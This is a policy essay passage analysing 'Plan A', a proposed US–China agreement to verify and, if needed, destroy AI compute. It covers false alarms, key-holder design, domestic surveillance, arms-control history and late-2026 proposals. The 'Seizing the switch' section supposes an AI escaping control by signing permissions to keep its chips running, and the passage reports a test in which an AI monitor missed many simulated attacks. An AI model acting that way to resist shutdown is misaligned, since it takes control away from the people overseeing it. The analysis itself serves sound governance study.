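Iraq also shows that inspections may not protect a state from a false accusation. In early 2003 the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq had prohibited weapons. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles and wanted more time, but the invasion began in March. Later searches found no stockpiles either. Historians still argue about how far the leaders believed their own claims, but the inspectors had no power to stop governments that had already decided to attack.

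Under an AI agreement, a government that wanted an excuse to act against its rival might find one in a false alarm. In the earlier example, 100 monitored sites produced about 36 false alarms a year, or roughly one every ten days. The government could wait for an alarm during a political crisis and reject every innocent explanation. It could also tamper with a monitoring device or plant evidence in its rival's computers.

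The accused state would struggle to clear itself, because no single record can rule out every forbidden training run, whereas finding one such run is enough to prove a violation. Harack and colleagues list this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges of verification. The state could publish all its logs, but that would reveal the secrets the sealed room was meant to protect.

A third party's computer in the sealed room could recheck the disputed work and publish only the result. The operator's own copies of the hashes would help expose a tampered tap. Continue messages would help with missing chips, because a government accused of hiding 10,000 chips could ask every key-holder to refuse those chips permission to run. If the switches worked, the chips would be useless wherever they were.

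Governments could also agree on a short list of violations that justify a shutdown, such as keeping inspectors out for more than a day or failing three independent checks. A state that forced a shutdown for any other reason would clearly be breaking the agreement. But a narrow list would miss unforeseen dangers, and it wouldn't settle disputes like the one over continual learning. Governments could keep the list for shutdowns and allow a brief suspension for other serious concerns, although suspensions could also be abused.

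### Seizing the switch

A criminal who controlled a signing key could demand a ransom. A third country might cause a shutdown, hoping the United States and China would blame each other. An AI system trying to escape human control could sign permissions to keep its own chips running, or withhold them from chips people were using to stop it.

Splitting control among several key-holders makes all of these abuses harder. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of gaining control of any given key. If one key is enough to keep the chips running, the risk is 5 per cent a year. If the chips need any two of three keys, the risk falls to about 0.7 per cent. An attacker who wanted to stop the chips would also have to block two key-holders instead of one.

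Requiring keys from two of three governments for a shutdown helps prevent abuse, but this protection depends on the keys failing independently. If all three governments stored their keys on the same type of device, a single flaw could expose every key. Using different devices would be safer, though it would make the system more expensive to check. The two-key requirement would also mean that China needed a partner to stop a real American violation.

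The people guarding the keys would probably rely on AI to watch for intruders, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. According to Axios, Anthropic's risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, included a test of the company's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight of the 40 every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so ordinary hackers might do worse, but a capable AI system or a foreign intelligence service might do just as well.

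Staff at data centres abroad have to be able to destroy the chips before an invading army arrives, so a disgruntled employee might do it in peacetime. Requiring two people to act together would reduce that risk. Requiring confirmation from the capital would reduce it further, but an invader could then cut the connection and capture the chips intact.

### Surveillance at home

Citizens have the most to fear from their own government. If AI does much of a country's work, the country's data centres will handle business plans, medical questions and political strategy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost all of this, because nearly every chip would be in a monitored building. The plan also bans new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so people who wanted a modern AI system would have to use one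 running in those buildings.

Plan A's main protection is zero data retention, meaning companies don't store what people ask. According to the essay, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers on these terms. Another 100 million could operate under a looser, "probabilistic" version, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. In the scenario's 2029, when the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, the two protected categories could cover about half of them. If the limits stayed the same and the unprotected category filled up, their share would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

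The essay also objects that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop governments from leaving the deal, but none to stop them from quietly dropping the privacy rules. Beijing and Washington would have little reason to punish each other for spying on their own citizens. A commenter argues more generally that governments able to carry out Plan A could always choose a version that gives them more power.

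Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would probably be worse under all but one of the alternatives the authors considered. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and the public could see how companies train it and how governments regulate it. In a significant concession, Kokotajlo also says that the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much more computing allowed under zero data retention.

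The Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing it to existing regulation. The United States already registers and inspects factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and check their customers' customers. AI companies also already monitor conversations. OpenAI banned a user's account after about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, and the user later killed eight people in Canada.

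These comparisons are convincing about chips, since few people would notice more paperwork at Nvidia, but less so about conversations. OpenAI's staff can already read some conversations, but that hardly makes it safe to build a system that gives governments easier access to far more of them. The essay acknowledges that a less idealistic government might adopt the open-weights ban and leave out the measures that spread power.

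Aarne and Petrie offer a different reassurance, that their hardware would allow only deliberate verification. The user of the chips would always know what was being checked and could refuse an illegal demand. But that user is usually the company running the data centre. Someone asking a chatbot for medical advice wouldn't know about the demand and couldn't refuse it.

Inspections conflict with privacy because inspectors can recheck a job only if the operator has kept a record of it. But inspectors don't need the whole record for long. Suppose a site answers 100 million requests a day and inspectors recheck 1,000 of them. They could choose their sample an hour after each batch of traffic, when the hashes would already prevent the operator from changing anything. The operator could then delete the rest, keeping only one conversation in 100,000, without reducing the odds of catching a large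 violation.

Quick deletion would have two drawbacks. If a whistleblower reported a violation from the previous month, most of the evidence would be gone, so governments might wait for new proof before acting. Someone would also have to check that the operator hadn't secretly given its government a copy. An independent inspectorate could do this, but only if both governments authorized it.

### How much time the safeguards take

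A waiting period would give officials time to notice a stolen key or talk an angry president out of a mistake. But in the earlier example of an intelligence explosion in 2033, destroying compute stops being worthwhile after about six days. Three independent checks would take three days, and a two-day waiting period would bring the total to five. Chips that had just renewed a one-day permission would then run until the end of the sixth day, leaving no useful time even if nobody hesitated.

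They could save two days by starting the waiting period at the first alarm and cancelling it if a later check found nothing wrong. But with 36 false alarms a year, they would keep announcing shutdowns that never happened, and each announcement could frighten investors or serve as a threat. Starting the waiting period early would not help in 2040, when China would have less than six hours.

A better compromise is to keep single sites quick to suspend but make permanent destruction slow. To prevent harassment, the agreement could limit each government to, say, 50 site-days of unexplained suspensions a year. That would cover the 36 expected false alarms if each took a day to investigate. Even if a government used its whole allowance for coercion, 100 sites would lose only 0.14 per cent of their working time.

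A government could still save its suspensions for a military crisis and then stop all 100 sites for half a day. A limit of five sites at a time would prevent that, but a real violation might involve more than five. A cheating state could also cause false alarms until its rival had no suspensions left, then start the forbidden project. The agreement would therefore need to allow extra suspensions when a second check confirmed an alarm, but that check would delay the response by another day.

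## Would the United States and China accept being this exposed?

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although a limit could leave both of them safer and richer. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because a rival's inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also learn enough to help the rival win a war. The usual explanation is that each state expects the other to cheat in secret, but they find this incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

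### Why inspectors frighten honest states

In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state could secretly build a new weapon, and its rival has to decide whether to offer concessions or respond with force. Inspections must catch cheating often enough that it doesn't pay. They must also reveal so little else that the rival wouldn't do better by attacking. Cheating doesn't pay when:

(chance that it comes to light) × (value of the deal to the cheat) ≥ (chance that it succeeds) × (gain from success) − (cost of trying)

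Suppose a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before anyone can react. The deal is worth 10 to the cheating state, and trying means a loss of 1. Other states would find out about a success even without inspectors. If the weapon would be worth 20, inspectors can deter cheating by catching only an eighth of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If it would be worth 40, they need to catch five-eighths. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would value success much more highly, so inspections would have to be very thorough.

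Thorough inspections are an obstacle to a deal because they reveal more than cheating. In the model, if they revealed only cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon was.

Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to verify any limits on armies and air forces. Britain resisted, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

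In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. The sealed computer room proposed for data centres follows the same principle.

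Coe and Vaynman study only a few negotiations, so they can't rule out other reasons for failure. But government papers show that officials worried about this problem at the time, and the three arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military build-up over two centuries.

A large data centre, like a battleship, is slow to build and easy to see. But the work inside it can switch quickly between civilian and military uses, much as an interwar aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that cooperation depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. AI chips make cooperation difficult on both counts, since the same chips can serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day.

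The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that favours competing harder, concludes that treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap is a category error. This is a good argument against a treaty limiting "AI" in general, but a weaker one against limits on chips. States can count chips, although they would still need the untested methods for checking what the chips are doing.

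### When vulnerability is the purpose

Coe and Vaynman treat exposure to attack as an unwanted side effect of inspections. Plan A creates it deliberately, which could make a deal easier to accept. If destroying compute returned both countries to roughly where they started, a state would gain little by signing a deal and then attacking.

Whether the United States and China would accept this exposure depends on how cold storage is divided and whether the vulnerability stays confined to new compute. A government might accept the arrangement in 2029 but find it intolerable in 2037, when most of its physical economy would be exposed too.

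The nearest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave almost all their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could protect two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The reasoning was that a state with good defenses might dare to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome them.

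The two governments wouldn't need to share a motive. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty appealed to people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the other side. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo similarly argues that someone who doubts that AI could escape human control might still support Plan A to prevent a world war, or to stop a president or chief executive from using AI to become a dictator.

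In other respects, the treaty is a weak precedent. Neither country had a shield that worked well, so each was promising not to build one rather than giving its rival a new means of attack. Satellites could spot the large radars that a national shield would need, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Each government also kept full control of its weapons, whereas under Plan A each would need its rival's permission to run its newest chips.

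### How long do such agreements last?

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, because the administration wanted to build missile defences. Russia objected, but no crisis followed.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
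| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| New START, its successor | 2011–2026 | It expired three years after Russia suspended participation |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018, with American participation | The United States withdrew |

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the last three agreements in the table to argue that states should expect to finish what they want to do under an AI agreement within a decade or two. Five of the six agreements lasted more than ten years, roughly the time Plan A needs. But the table leaves out the many negotiations that produced no agreement, and nuclear weapons changed much more slowly than AI does.

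Inspections can also stop long before a treaty ends. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia then suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine. That dispute had little to do with the two countries' missiles. A war over Taiwan could end AI inspections in the same way, and a six-year gap like the one under New START would be far more dangerous under Plan A.

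All three American withdrawals came under a president who hadn't signed the agreement. The Iran deal was especially easy to leave because President Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. An American president who wanted Plan A would also have to choose between a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a less formal deal, which might last only until the next election.

Kokotajlo argues that countries would have more reason to stay in Plan A each year, because their economies would increasingly depend on compute that the deal's collapse would destroy. The Iran deal had no comparable protection, since the United States could leave it without damaging its own economy. But this growing dependence could also make each government afraid to punish the other's violations.

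### What each side would give up

Under Plan A, the United States would keep its lead in compute but give up its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession, but suspects that Chinese intelligence already obtains most of the relevant secrets. He cares less about the exact terms than about having a deal, and negotiators could demand something from China in return.

Friedman thinks this misses the central problem. Access to American research and time to catch up would make the agreement attractive to Beijing but unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The National Institute for Public Policy similarly argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while trying to speed itself up.

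China also has reasons to refuse. Kokotajlo believes that its leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and expect to win in the long run, in which case they don't need a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and says China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident government may not believe that an eight-month gap threatens its survival.

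Whether both governments would prefer a deal to a race depends on how dangerous they think a race would be and how likely each thinks it is to win. Suppose that control of advanced AI is worth 100, and that a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not in a race, and puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. If the risk in a race is 50 per cent, the race is worth 50 in total and Plan A is worth 85, so the deal creates a gain of 35 for the two countries to share. Officials who put the risk at 10 per cent in a race and 5 per cent under the deal would see a gain of only 5.

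| | United States expects a 70% chance of winning, China 30% | United States expects 70%, China 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk of 50% in a race, 15% with a deal | Gain of 35 to share | Gain of 25 to share |
| Catastrophe risk of 10% in a race, 5% with a deal | Gain of 5 to share | No deal, because the two sides want 13 more than it is worth |

In the right-hand column, the two countries' expectations add up to 120 per cent, so at least one country must be wrong. They can still make a deal if they are frightened enough, but otherwise a little overconfidence is enough to prevent one. Judging by these illustrative numbers, Friedman's objection seems strongest for governments that see AI mainly as a source of power.

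Friedman also criticises Plan A for assuming that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand the stakes. They might understand the stakes and still prefer weaker AI under the Party's control to better AI that foreigners can inspect. That is plausible, particularly since the Party treats technological self-reliance as essential to its own security.

Kokotajlo expects the United States to be more reluctant than China. Americans may worry more about losing control of AI, but a country that is ahead finds it easier to believe that things are going well. If China caught up, the positions could reverse. In general, whoever is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the two governments might never want one at the same time unless something alarmed them both.

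The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, mostly starting a few months before AI systems take over AI research. In some of them, the players representing the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres, often after an AI had escaped, but by then it was usually too late. Games among people interested in AI risk are poor evidence of what real leaders would do, but they suggest that a scare big enough to produce a deal could come too late for the deal to help.

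Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, while the United States wants to preserve it. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a state's ambitions don't matter if inspectors would catch cheating quickly, because then neither an ambitious state nor a peaceful one could gain by cheating. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that states have managed arms control during tense periods as well as calmer ones. But Trachtenberg's point applies to off-switches, because an ambitious state is the one most likely to use them for blackmail.

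Even if China were willing, it might struggle to prove its good faith. Kokotajlo notes that, because of smuggling, the Chinese government may not know where all the country's chips are, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that as an excuse. To prove good faith, it matters more that China can locate its chips than that the United States can locate them. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the US chip export controls properly or repeal them.

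Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to do the same. The United States could, for example, require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China might catch up a little, but its companies copy so many American ideas that they would slow down too. Such a rule would test whether the United States would restrain its own companies before it asks for Chinese inspectors or accepts Chinese off-switches.

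### Who would settle an argument?

Governments could also refuse to sign because Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* was followed by an exchange with Kokotajlo, in which its author describes the choice facing a senior official in Beijing or Washington. The official would have to weigh the diffuse, uncertain danger from AI against the definite danger of letting a rival cripple the economy, which signing would create.

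Kokotajlo, who defends the plan's loose structure as better than no deal, describes it more fully in the 80,000 Hours interview. Each country would regulate its own companies, hundreds of officials on both sides would stay in touch, and a more formal process might develop later. His model is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even while Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trusting each other. But the two countries then had a common enemy in Germany, which had already attacked the Soviet Union, and their partnership broke down soon after Germany was defeated.

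Formal procedures don't guarantee agreement either. The World Trade Organization, which the critic offers as a model, lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges. The ABM Treaty set up a commission to handle complaints, but when the United States detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 that appeared to violate it, the Soviet Union didn't admit the violation until 1989. The treaty survived, which supports the view in War on the Rocks that people often misunderstand how violations affect an agreement. However, the United States and China might have to settle a dispute over AI within days.

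The two governments could agree that a disputed training method stays banned until both approve it, so neither would have to give a third country the deciding vote. Under this rule, in Plan A's example of continual learning, the Chinese company would stop its research before the presidents argued about it. But each government could block the other's most promising work for commercial reasons, and Kokotajlo wants to avoid giving either government that much control.

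### The authors' own odds

Plan A's authors give "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Friedman reports that their individual estimates for Plan A itself are slightly lower, at 3 to 15 per cent. They nevertheless call the plan "plausible enough to aim for" in their launch post for *AI 2040*.

One author separately estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within its first ten years. Friedman quotes the more precise figure of 48 per cent. Degrading could mean that the agreement survives but works much less well, so this isn't a 50 per cent chance of compute destruction.

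If the risk is the same every year, a 50 per cent chance of the deal ending or being damaged within ten years is about 6.7 per cent a year. The deal would have a 71 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting fifteen. If all the risk came instead from two American presidential elections, each would need about a 30 per cent chance of ending or damaging the deal to produce the same ten-year risk.

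Multiplying the two estimates gives a 2.5 to 10 per cent chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and keeps it in good order for ten years. The result is rough, because a world that managed to adopt the plan might also be better than average at maintaining it.

The project has also run about ten war games in which the players assumed from the start that the two countries wanted such a deal. These went much better than the others. But in about two of them, the players limited compute without opening up the research and learned little about safety, and then a new American administration lifted the limits. Ten games are too few to confirm a probability, but the failures fit the historical pattern of new presidents abandoning their predecessors' agreements.

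### Halting instead

MIRI, whose researchers criticised MAIM, proposes stopping the development of more powerful AI. Its proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about five years to complete a run that large, so an unmonitored cluster would be almost useless for breaking the ban. People could keep using existing AI systems.

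The two designs would expose different things.

| | Plan A | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|
| Places that inspectors visit | Mostly large data centres and chip factories | Also small clusters, including many at universities and companies |
| Research | Companies publish nearly all of it | Governments ban dangerous research and check on researchers |
| Wealth within a rival's reach | Grows with the new data centres and factories | Stays much smaller, because compute doesn't keep growing |
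| Position of the two countries | China catches up in algorithms | The American lead stays but loses much of its value |

A halt would reduce the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors don't need to see any code to confirm that a chip is switched off. Kokotajlo notes that inspectors could start today by visiting data centres and touching the machines to check that they are cold. But leaving chips idle would be very expensive, and monitoring the ones that still served customers would require the same methods as Plan A.

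Inspecting small clusters would make the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive for anything that is small, quick to build and similar to ordinary equipment. Sixteen chips fit into two standard servers, so inspectors might have to search military laboratories and university basements. Governments would also have to monitor scientists, which could be harder for the United States to accept than visits to an Amazon data centre.

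A halt would also have to last longer if researchers needed decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely. At a 6.7 per cent annual risk of failure, an agreement has an 18 per cent chance of lasting 25 years. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly for this reason, and would consider switching to a halt if stable deals could last for decades. If a halt failed, the world would at least have far less new compute to race with, whereas Plan A depends on governments destroying their compute.

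MIRI doesn't recommend waiting for clearer evidence, because it believes the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. But its own notes on nuclear precedents show that hurrying would be difficult. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START limits through separate agreements, and START alone took nine years to negotiate. If AI negotiations began in 2027 and took that long, they would finish in 2036, eight years after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

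### What governments were proposing in late 2026

In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*, and China published a plan for global AI governance three days later. The American strategy aims for technological dominance and doesn't offer to open American data centres to China. China's plan calls for international cooperation but doesn't invite foreign inspectors either. The chip tracking proposed in Congress would let the United States track chips in China, but wouldn't let China track chips in the United States.

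American policy can change quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a version of Claude over fears that users could get around its safeguards. This shows that the US government is willing to restrain an American company, but letting China do so would be a much larger step.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie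 Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The Qiushi essay is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view in July that Chinese leaders don't take the loss of control seriously. But the essay isn't a policy, and a government that fears AI can still refuse to let Americans into its data centres. The planned legislation would strengthen Beijing's control over Chinese companies. That could help China keep a future agreement, but it wouldn't give the United States the right to check compliance.

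Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The independent checks could eventually grow into inspections of compute, but the proposal doesn't call for rival governments to carry them out.

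Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

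On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year would be extremely fast by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the main nuclear powers lack serious dialogue even about replacing New START. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical questions about enforcing a deal matter only once adversaries are open to one in principle.

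None of these policies or proposals would give the United States or China the right to inspect the other's compute or the ability to shut it down. Friedman recommends starting with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, advance notice of certain activities and partial relief from export controls. These steps would also include managed access to declared civilian data centres, which would let each government's inspectors into a few of the other's buildings but would not allow them to turn anything off.
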